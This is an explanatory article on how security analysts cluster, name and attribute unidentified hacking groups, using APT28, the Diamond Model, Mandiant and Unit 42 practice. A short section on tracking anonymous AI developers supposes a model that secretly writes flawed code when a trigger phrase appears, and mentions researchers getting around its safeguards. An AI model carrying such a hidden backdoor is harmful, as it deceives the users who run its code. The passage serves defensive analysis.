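# Clustering and naming unidentified hackers, and whether unknown AI developers could be tracked the same way

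## What it means to track an attacker nobody has identified

In computer security, tracking an unidentified attacker means grouping break-ins that look like the work of one party, giving them a shared label, and adding new break-ins as they come to light. Security companies and government agencies can follow a group of hackers for years under a label like APT28 without being able to name any of its members. APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for a skilled intruder who picks targets deliberately and stays in their networks for a long time, often on behalf of a state.

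An intrusion, meaning any unauthorised entry into a computer or network, leaves traces. Some are specific details, which analysts call indicators, such as the address of a server that the malicious software contacted, a domain that the intruder registered, or a file's hash (a short string computed from the file's contents, which analysts use to recognise other copies). Other traces are habits, such as how an intruder words a deceptive email or carries stolen files out of a network. These are usually called tactics, techniques and procedures, or TTPs. An intruder can replace a server in an afternoon, but a team tends to keep working the way it has for years.

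Much of the evidence comes from telemetry, the private data a company collects from its own products, customers or servers. Timo Steffens, who entered the field at Germany's federal cybersecurity agency and later wrote a book on attribution, told the interviewer Lindsey O'Donnell-Welch that security companies have hundreds of thousands of sensors on machines worldwide.

Analysts use all this to build an activity cluster, a set of events grouped because they share features, with no claim yet about who did them. The threat actor is the person, team or organisation they believe is behind one or more clusters. The sponsor is the state, agency or company the actor works for. Attribution is a judgement, held with a stated confidence, that links activity to a cluster, an actor or a sponsor. People in the field often conflate these terms. "APT28", for example, has meant a body of related malware,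 the team that used it and, lately, a Russian military unit, and it took years to get from the first meaning to the last.

### APT28, from first traces to indictment

No single date marks the start of APT28 as a cluster. The fullest early account is *APT28*, a report that the American security company FireEye published in October 2014. Its analysts had assigned to the group malware built as early as mid-2007, but build dates don't show when anyone first saw the files as one party's work. The analysts also found a 2004 antivirus notice describing what looked like an early version of one of the group's tools. They did not assign that version to the group, because code passes from one group to another and they had no evidence of who controlled its server.

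By 2014 specialists knew the malware well, often under the name Sofacy. In Dark Reading's *Cyber Espionage Attacks Attributed to Russian Government*, a news story on FireEye's findings, researchers at a second company, iSight, said they had followed the same group for the past year, or since around autumn 2013. *APT28 Malware* (McWhorter, 2014) announced FireEye's label on 27 October 2014. Five days earlier, Trend Micro had described what FireEye regards as the same activity under a different name.

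FireEye said the group's sponsor was "a government based in Moscow" but admitted that it could not name an agency. Of 140 malware files, more than 89% had build times between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. in the time zone that then included Moscow, and more than 96% had weekday dates. Analysts could read a language setting in 103 files, and 59 of those were set to Russian. The group targeted Georgian ministries, Eastern European governments and armed forces, and NATO, which also suggests a Russian sponsor. This is decent evidence of the country but almost no help in identifying the agency, since Moscow office hours and Russian language settings fit several Russian agencies equally well.

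The next public step came on 14 June 2016, when CrowdStrike, another American company, announced that it had found two separate groups inside the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the governing body of the US Democratic Party. It had spent six weeks investigating and clearing the break-in. It called the groups Cozy Bear and Fancy Bear, and Fancy Bear is its name for APT28. The announcement, which CrowdStrike (2020) reprints with later updates, describes both as "believed to be closely linked" to Russian intelligence services. CrowdStrike's analysts already knew Fancy Bear from earlier cases, so the name may well be older than the announcement. *The Russian Expat Leading the Fight to Protect America*, Ward's 2016 magazine profile of the company's co-founder, credits a Washington Post story published the same day as the announcement with first publicly linking Fancy Bear to the GRU, Russia's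 military intelligence agency.

The US government was slower, and first said publicly on 7 October 2016 that the Russian government had directed the email thefts. On 29 December the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI issued a joint report, which FireEye's follow-up study, *APT28* (2017), treats as confirmation of what the company had been saying for two years. Journalists were the first to publish a unit number, while reporting on a different hack. In October 2017 the Russian site The Insider reported that a man it tied to the theft of Emmanuel Macron's emails served in the GRU's Unit 26165, according to Meduza's *Three days before Trump sits down with Putin, the U.S. Justice Department* (2018).

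On 13 July 2018, a US grand jury charged twelve GRU officers from Units 26165 and 74455 over the 2016 election hacks. The U.S. Department of Justice's announcement, *Grand Jury Indicts 12 Russian Intelligence Officers for Hacking Offenses*, does not use the name APT28, so outsiders had to make the match. Much of that match rests on a hacking tool called X-Agent. The Grand Jury for the District of Columbia's *Indictment* (2018) gives Unit 26165's street address in Moscow and identifies the lieutenant colonel whose department developed and managed X-Agent. CrowdStrike's *Danger Close* had already described Fancy Bear as the tool's only known operator, and FireEye lists X-Agent as another name for a backdoor that it had put in the APT28 cluster in 2014. An analyst in Dark Reading's *Mueller Probe Yields Hacking Indictments for 12 Russian Military Officers* said only that Unit 26165 "resembles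 APT28". The charges are also allegations, which prosecutors would have to prove at trial.

Vendors suspected Russia well before anyone charged the unit. FireEye publicly blamed Moscow three years and eight months before the indictment, and nearly two years before the US government accused Russia of the election hacks.

### From "how" to "who"

Steffens divides this work into four steps, which he calls the 4C model: collect, cluster, charge and communicate. Analysts first collect data of many types from many sources. They then cluster attacks that are technically and strategically alike, on the assumption that the same people carried them out. In the charge step, they analyse the cluster to identify the country, organisation or individuals responsible. Finally, they decide whether and how to communicate the result. By October 2014, FireEye had collected, clustered and communicated in the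 APT28 case, and had partly completed the charge step.

Steffens thinks clustering is the hardest step to get right, though the public cares most about the charge. He told O'Donnell-Welch that security companies usually agree on the likely country but disagree "fervently" about whether a given server belongs to group A or group B. This is partly because groups change. Developers switch jobs, take code with them or set up as contractors, and analysts keep assigning their work to the old group. Clustering errors can also affect later attributions. Once a cluster has an accepted culprit, analysts who link a new attack to it can cite the earlier finding and skip the later steps. If the cluster combines two actors' work, one can then be blamed for the other's attacks.

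In The Record's *Cyber Attribution Is More Art Than Science*, Steffens also explains why a grand jury, not a vendor, named the officers. Attribution is mostly a by-product of a security company's work, because its analysts are paid to protect customers and only occasionally come across clues to an attacker's identity. Law enforcement sets out to identify people, and naming a country isn't enough because prosecutors can only indict individuals. It can also seize servers and demand records from social networks, which a company cannot do.

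In a paper for the security company DomainTools from about 2021, the analyst Joe Slowik describes attribution as a continuum from "how" to "who". Behavioural attribution, at the "how" end, links an event to a cluster of similar events on technical evidence alone. Primary attribution, at the "who" end, identifies a specific organisation or person and usually requires warrants, intercepted communications or human sources. Statements such as "this incident is linked to China" fall between the two, and Slowik calls them general attribution.

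Slowik argues that attributing an attack only to a country is of little use, because a country is not one actor. Unit 74455 of the GRU attacked Ukraine's electricity grid and released NotPetya, a destructive program that spread in 2017, while operations linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, have overwhelmingly been espionage. A victim who learns only that "Russia" is in the network does not know whether to expect espionage or destruction. He also points out that primary attribution goes out of date. An indictment covers only the acts it describes, so linking later attacks to the same group again depends on resemblance.

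FireEye's 2014 attribution of APT28 falls in Slowik's middle. It was right about the country, as far as anyone can now tell, but his complaint is about usefulness, and the DNC case supports him. Both intruders were Russian, so analysts could distinguish them by cluster but not by country. By Ward's account, Cozy Bear had been stealing email for more than a year, while Fancy Bear had been inside for only a few weeks and had gone after the research department's files on Donald Trump and other Republicans. Nor did anyone have to re-sort the malware because of a disagreement about who was behind Cozy Bear. CrowdStrike's experts took it to be part of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, whereas Slowik places it with the SVR.

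### What practitioners want to know

*Expert Insights into Advanced Persistent Threats* (2025), by Saha, Mattei and colleagues, offers evidence on how practitioners weigh how an attack was carried out against who was behind it. The researchers interviewed 15 practitioners, including incident responders, malware analysts and threat-intelligence researchers, each with at least five years' experience. They used the answers to build a decision tree with three levels.

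At the lowest level, an organisation decides whether it faces an advanced intruder or only generic crime. Signs of an advanced intruder include quiet, targeted work and lateral movement, which means moving from one machine to others inside the network. If the intruder appears advanced and the organisation has the staff, analysts move on to TTP attribution, comparing the intruder's methods and tools with records of earlier cases. Thirteen of the 15 stressed this practice. Some then go on to country attribution, using further clues such as server locations, working hours, word choice and reused custom tools.

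Saha and colleagues found that practitioners typically care more about an attacker's methods and motives than its identity. Seven of the 15 said that a victim's first concern is the extent of the break-in. One research director said that the name of a country or group "comes right at the end, if at all", because clients mainly want to be sure the attackers are gone. Naming a country is also risky. Intruders share infrastructure and rent cloud servers that vanish within hours, so the evidence is often poor, and a wrong accusation can have diplomatic or legal consequences.

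Four participants did describe cases in which the attacker's country would change their response. One imagined defending a Ukrainian network and said he would remove Russian intruders before Chinese ones, because he expected the Russians to wipe everything and the Chinese to linger. That is a sensible bet in wartime Ukraine, but Russian intruders don't always behave that way. Cozy Bear stayed in the DNC's network for a year. The sample is small and mostly American and European, and the researchers decline to generalise from their counts, so the study is better evidence of how participants reason than of how common each view is.

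### What a defender can do with a cluster that has no sponsor

An analyst can learn quite a lot by tracking an unidentified attacker. After matching one suspicious file to a known cluster, the analyst can search the same network for every other indicator and habit in that cluster. A security engineer in the Saha study called these "pivot points". According to Ward, the malware at the DNC was sending data to the same servers that intruders had used against the German parliament in 2015. An analyst can make that connection without knowing who rented the servers.

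Knowing a group's habits also helps defenders remove it. CrowdStrike had noticed that both groups kept coming back to swap their implants and open new channels. Removing one infected machine at a time would not work against such intruders, so over a single weekend in June 2016 the company replaced the software on every DNC computer at once. It finished 25 months before the indictment. Defenders can also use a cluster to learn what an intruder wanted but failed to get. One of Saha's interviewees described a group that had tried and failed to reach a company's point-of-sale machines, so the defenders knew to guard those machines after they had contained the attack. A label also helps defenders warn other organisations. FireEye released indicators with its 2014 report so that others could look for APT28 in their own networks.

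Nobody can sanction or indict a cluster that hasn't been linked to a person or organization, and Steffens calls attribution a prerequisite for any diplomatic response. Technical evidence also reveals little about motive, except in obvious cases such as code written to destroy data.

### The same question for AI models

An AI model can also be released anonymously, meaning that someone offers it for use or download without naming its developer. A stealth model is an anonymous release that a public platform hosts by arrangement with the developer, usually before an official launch, so the platform knows who the developer is. When an unknown account uploads a model file, the developer may be the only one who knows who made it.

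Someone might want to follow such a developer across several releases for much the same reasons that a defender follows a cluster. Suppose users find that an anonymous model inserts flaws into the code it writes whenever a certain phrase appears in the request, and months later another anonymous model appears under a different account. Anyone deciding whether to run the second model would want to know if it came from the same developer, and could act on the answer without learning the developer's name. If so, a researcher who had found a way around the first model's safeguards would know what to try on the second. A regulator might care more about how quickly the developer is improving, and would worry more about one whose third release comes close to the best public models than about a hobbyist with one mediocre upload.

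Tracking unknown AI developers differs from tracking hackers in some ways. An intrusion has a victim who holds logs and has a reason to share them, whereas an anonymous model release may harm nobody, and its developer may be an ordinary company that plans to announce itself next month. Outsiders can study the model's answers and, if it is downloadable, its weights, but they have no record of the developer moving through somebody else's network. Shared components cause nearly the same difficulty in both cases. Developers often make new models by further training, merging or editing an existing base model, so two anonymous releases can closely resemble each other because they share a base model, even if different developers made them. Similarly, an intrusion analyst interviewed by Saha and colleagues described a single company that wrote the malware for about ten different Chinese groups, so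 he could tell that an attacker was Chinese but not which group it was.

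## Deciding whether two intrusions belong together

When analysts decide whether a new intrusion belongs in an existing cluster, they can mistakenly put two actors' work into one cluster (a false merge) or track one actor's work as two clusters (a false split). For years they made these judgements largely by intuition. In *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis*, Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz (2013) tried to turn what good analysts already did into a procedure others could repeat and check.

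### Cause and resemblance

The model's basic unit is the event, which is one step of an attack. Each event has four core features: the adversary who took the step, the capability they used (such as malware or a technique), the infrastructure they used it over (such as a server or an email account) and the victim. Caltagirone and colleagues draw these as the corners of a diamond. Analysts move along the lines between corners to find things they don't yet know, which they call pivoting. For example, they can use malware on a victim's machine to find the server it contacts, then use the server to find other victims. They also record the event's time, phase, result, direction and method, and the resources it required, and they attach a confidence value to each entry. Most entries start out blank, and the adversary corner may stay blank for years if the attacker is unidentified.

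The SolarWinds break-in, which FireEye discovered in December 2020, shows how analysts fill in the corners. *A Comprehensive Survey of Advanced Persistent Threat Attribution* (Rani, Saha and Shukla, 2024) describes the capability as Sunburst, malware that the intruders hid in updates to SolarWinds' Orion software. The infrastructure was a set of constantly changing domains, and the victims included US government agencies and large companies. Analysts could then name the adversary as APT29, which CrowdStrike calls Cozy Bear, because the code resembled that group's earlier code, and the targets and the months of quiet waiting also fitted the group.

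Two events can belong together because one led to the other or because they look alike. Caltagirone and colleagues call a chain of causally linked events an activity thread, and a set of similar events or threads an activity group. Each activity thread covers one adversary's work against one victim, though links can also run from one thread to another.

"The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis" illustrates causal links with an invented case. An attacker finds the email addresses of a company's network administrators on web forums and sends them a malicious attachment. One administrator opens it. The attacker uses that machine as a relay to look for another target, a research company, whose chief research officer soon receives the same attachment from the administrator's own email address. The second attack depended on the first, so an analyst can link them without comparing styles. The analyst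 doesn't yet know how the attacker got the officer's address, so they add a hypothetical event, in which the attacker read the administrator's contact list, and look for evidence of it in the machine's logs. For each link in a thread, the analyst records a confidence level and what the earlier step supplied to the later one. They also label the link as actual or hypothetical, and note whether the step was necessary or only one of several routes.

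Analysts often lack that kind of evidence. When two companies suffer break-ins a year apart, there may be nothing to go on but resemblance, and for this the Diamond Model lays down six steps:

1. State the question that the grouping should answer.
2. Choose the features to compare, and give each a weight.
3. Sort the known events and threads into groups.
4. Add new events to the groups as they arrive.
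5. Analyse the groups to answer the question.
6. Redefine the groups from time to time, to find and correct mistakes.

Caltagirone and colleagues call the chosen features and their weights a feature vector, written ⟨(f₁, w₁), (f₂, w₂), …, (fₙ, wₙ)⟩. Each f is a feature and each w is its importance, a number above 0 and up to 1. A grouping function takes the question, the feature vector and the events, and returns a set of groups. It may have to place every event in a group, or it may leave some out.

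A feature can also be a sequence of steps, such as a web search for administrators, then a malicious email, then a particular exploit. The analyst can allow other events in between, so two intrusions can still match if the server or malware changes. In one worked example, the function searches 17 events and threads for threads that contain a certain three-step sequence. It joins two such threads if each has an event with the same IP address and the same malware hash, with at least medium confidence. This produces three groups and leaves two events and one thread ungrouped.

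Caltagirone and colleagues did not say which function to use in practice. They expected different problems to need different ones and left the choice of the best features to later research. Analysts who use the model therefore have to make these choices themselves, and may group the same intrusions differently.

### The question decides the features

Much of the procedure depends on the question in step 1. Caltagirone and colleagues point out that the features which group events by attacker will not always group them by the malware's author. For example, an analyst looking for the company mentioned earlier, which wrote malware for about ten Chinese groups, would give weight to the code and the programmers' habits. An analyst trying to tell the company's customers apart should mostly ignore the code and look at servers, targets and working methods. The two analysts would sort the same files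 into different groups, and both could be right. Now that attackers use AI agents, analysts can also ask which AI model ran an attack and inside which harness (the software that carries out the model's choices). *Say Shibboleth* (2026) tries to answer that question.

Analysts can also answer one of these questions and believe they have answered the other. *Hesperus is Phosphorus* (2025), a study of how companies name attackers, gives the example of the hacking tool Winnti. Analysts at first attributed related intrusions to a single "Winnti Group", but later found that several actors were using the tool or had ties to the original group. The first grouping was a reasonable list of where the tool had turned up, but treating it as one actor was a false merge.

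### Turning resemblance into a number

By 2019 FireEye, now called Mandiant, was following 50 named groups and thousands of unattributed clusters. Its analysts compared clusters by hand and could not keep up. *Going ATOMIC* (Berninger, 2019) describes the statistical model that the company built to help them. The model uses a method that data scientists also use to find similar books or films.

The model starts with a summary document for each cluster, divided into topics such as malware, infrastructure and communication methods. Each topic lists terms and how many times analysts have recorded them. The model weights each term by its term frequency–inverse document frequency (TF-IDF), which is the product of two numbers. Term frequency is the term's share of all the cluster's records in that topic. Inverse document frequency is the natural logarithm of the ratio of all clusters to clusters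 containing the term. The product is high for a custom tool that one cluster uses heavily and few others use, and close to zero for something like deceptive email, which nearly every group uses.

Each cluster now has a row of numbers for each topic, which can be pictured as an arrow. The model compares two clusters on a topic by taking the cosine of the angle between their arrows. Since none of the numbers are negative, the result ranges from 0, for clusters with no weighted terms in common, to 1, for arrows that point the same way. The arrows' lengths don't affect the result, so a small new cluster can closely match a group with years of records, the kind of match FireEye most wanted to find.

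To see how much the weighting matters, suppose a company tracks 1,000 clusters. A rare piece of malware, X, occurs in 5 of them, and a common tool, Y, in 600. The weight of X is ln(1,000/5), or about 5.30, and that of Y is ln(1,000/600), or about 0.51. Cluster A's malware records are 40% X and 60% Y, cluster B's are 60% X and 40% Y, and cluster C's are all Y.

| Invented cluster | Share of X | Share of Y | Similarity to A, unweighted | Similarity to A, weighted |
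|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 60% | 40% | 0.92 | 0.997 |
| C | 0% | 100% | 0.83 | 0.14 |

Without weights, A is the arrow (0.4, 0.6) and C is (0, 1). Their cosine is 0.6 divided by A's length of 0.72, which gives 0.83. This looks like a strong match, although all they share is a tool that most clusters use. With weights, A becomes (2.12, 0.31) and C becomes (0, 0.51). A's arrow now points almost entirely towards X, so the cosine drops to 0.14. Cluster B also has the rare malware, so its cosine with A rises to almost 1.

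Cosine similarity can overrate a match on a common tool. Suppose a cluster D, like C, has only the common tool, Y. Both arrows then point straight along Y, so C and D score a perfect 1 on malware, however common Y is. Y's low weight shortens both arrows, but cosine similarity does not depend on length. The scores on other topics have to correct for this, so how the model combines topics matters a good deal.

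FireEye first took a plain average across topics, but this didn't match its analysts' intuition. They felt that malware and methods should count for more than server locations or target industries, but couldn't find weights free of their own bias. The team decided to learn the weights from known examples, but had too few because analysts had compared only a tiny fraction of the possible pairs. Two data scientists suggested making thousands of artificial clusters by drawing random samples from the records of well-established groups. Two samples counted as similar if they came from the same group and dissimilar otherwise. A regression model then found the topic weights that best separated the similar pairs from the dissimilar ones.

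The team also used the artificial clusters to evaluate the model. It measured how many samples from the same group the model matched correctly, how far each topic's scores differed between related and unrelated pairs, and how accurately the regression classified the pairs. Berninger gives no figures for these measures. He reports that the model went into use in December 2018 and had helped to find or justify dozens of merges by March 2019, with analysts still making the decisions.

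Artificial clusters are probably easier to match than real ones. Two random samples of one group's records cover the same years and often the same investigations, whereas a real new cluster may begin just after a group has replaced its tools. If analysts had earlier merged two actors by mistake, the model would also have learned to group their work together. Berninger acknowledges that analysts enter data inconsistently, and that the model relied on the date they recorded an activity because it did not yet fully use the date the activity happened. As he says, an attacker's recent activity should probably count for more than what it did five years ago.

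Weighting terms one at a time also misses combinations. *Adversary Brains* (2026) gives the example of an intruder who resets a user's multi-factor login, adds a new identity provider and then loosens an access policy. Each step is routine, so TF-IDF would give each a low weight, but the sequence is distinctive. Analysts using the Diamond Model can treat such a sequence as a feature, but they have to notice it first.

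### How distinctive attackers' habits are

All of this assumes that attackers differ in ways that analysts can record. In *From IOCs to Group Profiles*, Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero (2025) checked this assumption against two public collections of threat reports. ATT&CK, run by the American non-profit MITRE, catalogues attackers' techniques and known groups. Malpedia covers many more groups but does not list their techniques.

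Only 52 of the 152 groups in ATT&CK, or 34%, had a technique that the catalogue linked to no other group. The most common technique, getting a user to open a malicious file, was linked to 79 groups. Malware distinguished more of the groups, with 73% having some of their own. But when the researchers combined both collections, and added the software flaws that groups had exploited and further techniques from the original reports, 64% of 807 groups still had no technique, software or exploited flaw unique to them.

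That last figure makes attackers seem more alike than the evidence warrants, because most of the groups with nothing unique had no techniques, software or flaws recorded in the collections at all. This was true of 389 of the 807 groups. Of the other 418, about 70% did have something unique. Thin records can also make a habit look unique when it isn't. ATT&CK links only APT28 to flooding a network with traffic to knock it offline, but the researchers think other groups have probably done it too.

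Generic techniques also create false resemblances, in real data as in the example of clusters C and D. TA459 and APT12 each had five techniques in their profiles and shared three, which made them one of the 12 most similar pairs in ATT&CK. All three were among the generic ones, such as sending a malicious attachment.

Others have found that techniques alone don't sort attacks well. *The Procedural Semantics Gap in Structured CTI* (2025) tried to group whole campaigns by their ATT&CK techniques, but the groups overlapped badly however many the researchers allowed. *ARCANE* (2026) describes attackers by 24 behavioural features. The most sophisticated attackers, whom defenders most want to follow, were hard to tell apart because they take the same precautions. They hide behind the anonymity network Tor, change tools often and fake their language settings. The researchers suggest looking at targets,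 timing and reused infrastructure instead, but they have not yet tested whether that helps.

### Grading the evidence

In the Diamond Model, every feature of an intrusion should have a confidence value, but the model doesn't specify how to set it. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, uses a version of the Admiralty System, a grading scheme from naval intelligence. Analysts give each piece of evidence for a link a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of the information. Two Unit 42 researchers, Wilhoit and Falcone, presented the approach at a conference in September 2025 (*From clusters to actors*) and called it a "quantifiable scoring mechanism".

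| Source | Meaning | Information | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reliable, with no doubts | 1 | Confirmed by independent sources |
| B | Usually reliable, with minor doubts | 2 | Probably true: unconfirmed, but logical and consistent with the rest |
| C | Fairly reliable, with some doubts | 3 | Possibly true: fits some of what is known |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtfully true: possible, but nothing else supports it |
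| E | Unreliable, with a history of invalid information | 5 | Improbable: other information contradicts it |
| F | Too little information to judge | 6 | No basis for a judgement |

Many kinds of evidence have a default grade. Unit 42's own telemetry starts at A, and analysts lower the grade if they find that an intruder may have tampered with the logs. An IP address starts at 4, since one address can host many unrelated services and can soon pass to somebody else. Analysts can improve that grade if, for example, the address is written into the malware's configuration and they see infected machines contacting it during a live investigation. Evidence graded A2 counts for much more than evidence graded C3.

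The 4 for an IP address doesn't quite fit the Admiralty scale. An analyst may be certain that a victim's machine contacted an address but unsure whether the address points to one attacker, and the Admiralty definitions don't cover that second question. Unit 42 partly handles this by separately checking how rare and how lasting each indicator is. The published framework also has no formula for combining the grades, so two careful analysts could reach different verdicts from the same scoresheet. Unit 42's analysts write down their reasons for changing a default, which gives them a record of where they disagree.

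Unit 42 illustrates the method with Bookworm, malware it first described in 2015. While studying servers used by an actor it calls Stately Taurus, its analysts noticed that some overlapped with systems used by a variant of Bookworm. In 2023 Unit 42 assigned the old Bookworm activity to a cluster and linked it to Stately Taurus. The analysts entered the hashes, domains and other traces in the scoresheet, and in 2025 they declared the link complete.

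### How one wrong link attracts more

Shared tools and hosting can lead analysts to link unrelated intrusions, and Caltagirone and colleagues warned that one such mistake leads to more. Once an unrelated event is in a group, analysts compare new events with it too, and add those that resemble it.

The invented clusters illustrate this with numbers. Suppose an analyst wrongly merges C into A, and the two have equally many malware records. The merged cluster is 20% X and 80% Y. Any other cluster with only the common tool would have scored 0.14 against A, but it scores 0.36 against the merged cluster. If the analyst merges a second cluster like this, the same size as C, the next one scores 0.53, and after a third the score is 0.66. The score rises because each merge makes the cluster more like the newcomers, although the evidence about them is no better than it was at the start.

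In the Diamond Model's sixth step, analysts re-examine the groups and, if necessary, change the features and weights that led to mistakes. Caltagirone and colleagues say this usually happens after someone comes across evidence of a wrong classification. Unit 42 tells its analysts to look for such evidence. For instance, a sudden change in a cluster's methods or targets may mean that it contains more than one actor.

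Shared code has misled analysts even about groups with opposing targets. *ADAPT it!* (Saha, Blasco and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of malicious files that analysts first attributed to either Sidewinder or Donot, two groups that target Pakistan. The files turned out to belong to Transparent Tribe, which mainly targets the Indian government and military. The paper explains that all three groups had reused parts of the same code.

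Analysts sometimes find overlaps between intrusions that they can't explain. Between June and August 2025, an unknown attacker targeted academics and foreign-policy experts with messages about Iranian politics. *Crossed wires*, a report by the security company Proofpoint, calls the attacker UNK_SmudgedSerpent. The Hacker News (2025) lists known Iranian groups with similar methods, including TA453, also known as Charming Kitten, and TA455. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UNK_SmudgedSerpent Targets Academics With Political Lures*, Proofpoint's researchers thought the groups might buy infrastructure from the same supplier, or that staff might have moved between Iranian contractors. The researchers put the activity in a new cluster. This risks a false split, but analysts can merge two clusters more easily than they can separate one after other events have been added to it.

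### Attacks divided among several actors

Even a single break-in may be the work of several parties. Cisco Talos, the threat-research group of the network company Cisco, sees more and more attacks in which one actor gets in and another takes over. Analysts used to assume that each intrusion was the work of one actor unless something suggested otherwise. Talos now thinks they may have to start by assuming there were several.

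Talos imagines an attack with four participants. A criminal buys malware from a developer to steal passwords and other data. A distribution service spreads the malware for a fee, as it does for many other customers. When the criminal finds that one of the infected machines belongs to a valuable target, he sells the access to a ransomware gang, which encrypts the victim's files and demands payment. An analyst who pivots from the distribution service's servers will find plenty of other malware and victims, almost all of them unrelated to the criminal who hired the service.

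To avoid this mistake, Talos draws a separate diamond for each actor and labels the connections between them, for example "purchased from", "handover from" or "leaked from". An analyst building a profile of one actor can then see which connections not to follow. The analyst must first discover these relationships, and Talos lists signs to look for. An intruder may rush to gain control of a whole network and then go quiet for weeks. New malware that connects to different servers may appear, or an advertisement on a criminal forum may describe a company very like the victim.

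Talos investigated a case of this kind in 2023. Intruders spent six days in a company's network, stole passwords and installed a custom backdoor, which Talos calls LAGTOY. Nearly three weeks later, someone using the methods of Cactus, a known ransomware gang, moved through the same network and launched a ransomware attack within days. Talos considered three explanations: Cactus had carried out both intrusions, two unrelated groups had broken into the same company, or one group had passed its access to the other.

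The two waves of activity had no tools or servers in common, and the early intruders deleted the account they had created before they left. Nobody used LAGTOY during the attack. Three weeks passed between the waves, and ransomware gangs rarely wait that long to use good access. All this was evidence against Cactus having carried out both waves. But the second wave began with passwords stolen in the first, so the two were connected. Talos then recognised LAGTOY as a backdoor that Mandiant had already tied to UNC961, a group whose break-ins had often come before ransomware attacks by others. Talos concluded with high confidence that this group, which it calls ToyMaker, had given Cactus its access.

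An analyst who compared only the features of the two waves would have separated them and missed the connection. One who followed the stolen passwords and assumed a single actor would have added LAGTOY to Cactus's toolkit, and might have blamed Cactus for ToyMaker's next break-in. Identifying ToyMaker and Cactus as separate but connected actors is also more useful to defenders, who now know that a machine with LAGTOY on it may later be attacked with ransomware.

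### How well automated linking works

Several research teams have tried to automate linking malware files, usually called samples. ADAPT, built by Saha, Blasco and colleagues in 2024, handles documents as well as programs. To find files from the same group, it extracts traces such as web addresses, file paths, email addresses and Bitcoin wallets, looks up details of the servers behind the addresses, and drops any trace that occurs in more than 75% of samples. It then repeatedly merges the most similar clusters. In one case it joined two fake cryptocurrency-trading apps from separate campaigns by Lazarus, a North Korean group, partly because they contained similar email addresses and the same Bitcoin pattern.

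The researchers collected 6,134 samples from 92 groups, but they measured accuracy on a separate set of 230, from 22 campaigns and 17 groups. When ADAPT sorted those by group, its precision was 92% and its recall was 89%. Precision is the share of its assignments that were right, and recall is the share of each group's samples that it found. When it sorted by campaign, precision was slightly higher, at 93% for programs and 95% for documents. These scores reflect false merges but hardly any false splits, because the researchers named each cluster after the group with the most samples in it. If ADAPT had split one group's files into two clean clusters, both would have received the right name and the scores would not have dropped.

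The researchers examined selected cases from the full collection and found errors in some. ADAPT grouped samples from Gamaredon, Wizard Spider and APT29 because it had no server details for them and they all contained standard Windows file paths. It found server details for only 38% of all samples. The researchers also warn that ADAPT may merge unrelated groups that use Cobalt Strike, a commercial security-testing tool that many attackers have adopted.

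They then tried it on 44 samples whose group nobody had established, and it assigned nine to known groups. Comments on a public malware-scanning site supported four of these assignments, and a fifth was at least consistent with what outsiders knew. The tool assigned a sixth to APT10, but the site's users had linked it to APT3, another Chinese group. The other three had no public attribution to compare. This is a reasonable result for an automatic tool, but well below 92%.

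*High-Precision APT Malware Attribution with Out-of-Scope Resilience* (Williams, Sobey and Karafili, June 2026) reported a better result. It started from a flaw in most earlier systems, which have to assign every sample to one of the groups in their training data. When the researchers removed Gorgon Group from the training data of such a system, it labelled many of that group's samples as APT28 or APT29. Gorgon Group is thought to be based in Pakistan, so a defender could have wrongly suspected Russia.

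Their own method, which extracts features the way ADAPT does, trains separate classifiers for each known group and applies them in order, starting with the most trustworthy. If no classifier's confidence is high enough, the sample gets no label. In a test with 12 groups, the most cautious version made 87% fewer wrong assignments than a system that had to assign every sample to a group, but also 14% fewer correct ones. In the hardest test, the researchers added ADAPT's data, trained the method on 12 groups and included samples from 60 others. It gave no label to 94% of the samples from those 60 groups. It labelled 70% of the samples from the 12 training groups, and the researchers report a precision of 92%.

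The 92% precision figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that 87% of the test samples came from unfamiliar groups. Out of 1,000 samples, 870 would be from unfamiliar groups, and if the method wrongly labelled 6% of those, it would make about 52 errors. It would also label about 91 of the 130 samples from known groups, so more than a third of all its labels would be wrong. Either the 92% leaves out samples from unfamiliar groups, as one sentence in the paper suggests, or the 87% is too high. Anyone using such a tool would need to know which, because most of what an analyst sees may well come from unfamiliar groups.

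Both teams also took their correct answers from earlier human attributions, so their scores measure agreement with analysts. Williams and colleagues' two data sets shared 514 samples, and the labels matched for 99% of them. This suggests that clerical errors are rare, but both data sets could still repeat the same mistaken report.

The newer method is only partly useful for tracking an unidentified attacker. It can flag a file that doesn't seem to come from any known group, which is valuable because a forced match would start a false merge. But it puts all such files in a single category and cannot determine whether any two came from the same attacker.

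## Opening, merging and promoting a cluster

Mandiant's analysts used to force new activity into groups they already knew, because activity without a known group was ignored. To stop this, the company created "uncategorized" (UNC) groups, which are identified only by number. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), analysts open a UNC group when they find activity that they can't confidently link to an existing group. They add new traces as they find them, and may later merge the group with another or promote it to a named threat actor.

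Few clusters ever get a permanent name. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2021* (2021), the company opened 652 UNC groups in 2020, merged 75 groups and promoted one. By then it had tracked more than 2,400 groups and had combined or eliminated about 500 of them. Of the roughly 1,900 that remained, only 52 were in its two main named series, 41 as APT groups and 11 as FIN groups (financially motivated criminals). Of the 246 groups whose intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2020, 236 were UNC groups, which have no permanent name. By the end of 2025, the total number of groups it had tracked had passed 5,000.

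### Unit 42's three levels

Unit 42 sorts activity into three levels and has published what evidence it looks for at each. The lowest level is the activity cluster. Analysts usually need at least two related events to open one, and they must write down why they think the link is more than a coincidence. In an example from Unit 42, someone sends a bank an email with a malicious attachment, a second bank reports an infection with the same file hash, and a blog post connects that hash to a suspected phishing campaign. These events are enough to open a cluster, even if nobody knows who sent the email or what the sender did next. The cluster's label consists of CL, a tag for the suspected motive and a number, as in CL-STA-0001. The tags are STA for a state, CRI for crime, MIX for both and UNK for unknown.

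Calling activity a temporary threat group, with the prefix TGR, is a stronger claim because analysts must be confident that a single actor carried out all of it. They normally observe the activity for at least six months to avoid mistaking unrelated, opportunistic attacks for one actor's work. They also map it onto the Diamond Model.

To promote the group to a named threat actor, analysts need high confidence, strong evidence from several reliable sources, and several tracked items for each of the model's four features. They must also know the actor's motive. A review board drawn from several research teams discusses the findings before either promotion. A cluster cannot skip the middle level, a rule Unit 42 had already set out in *It's All in the Name*.

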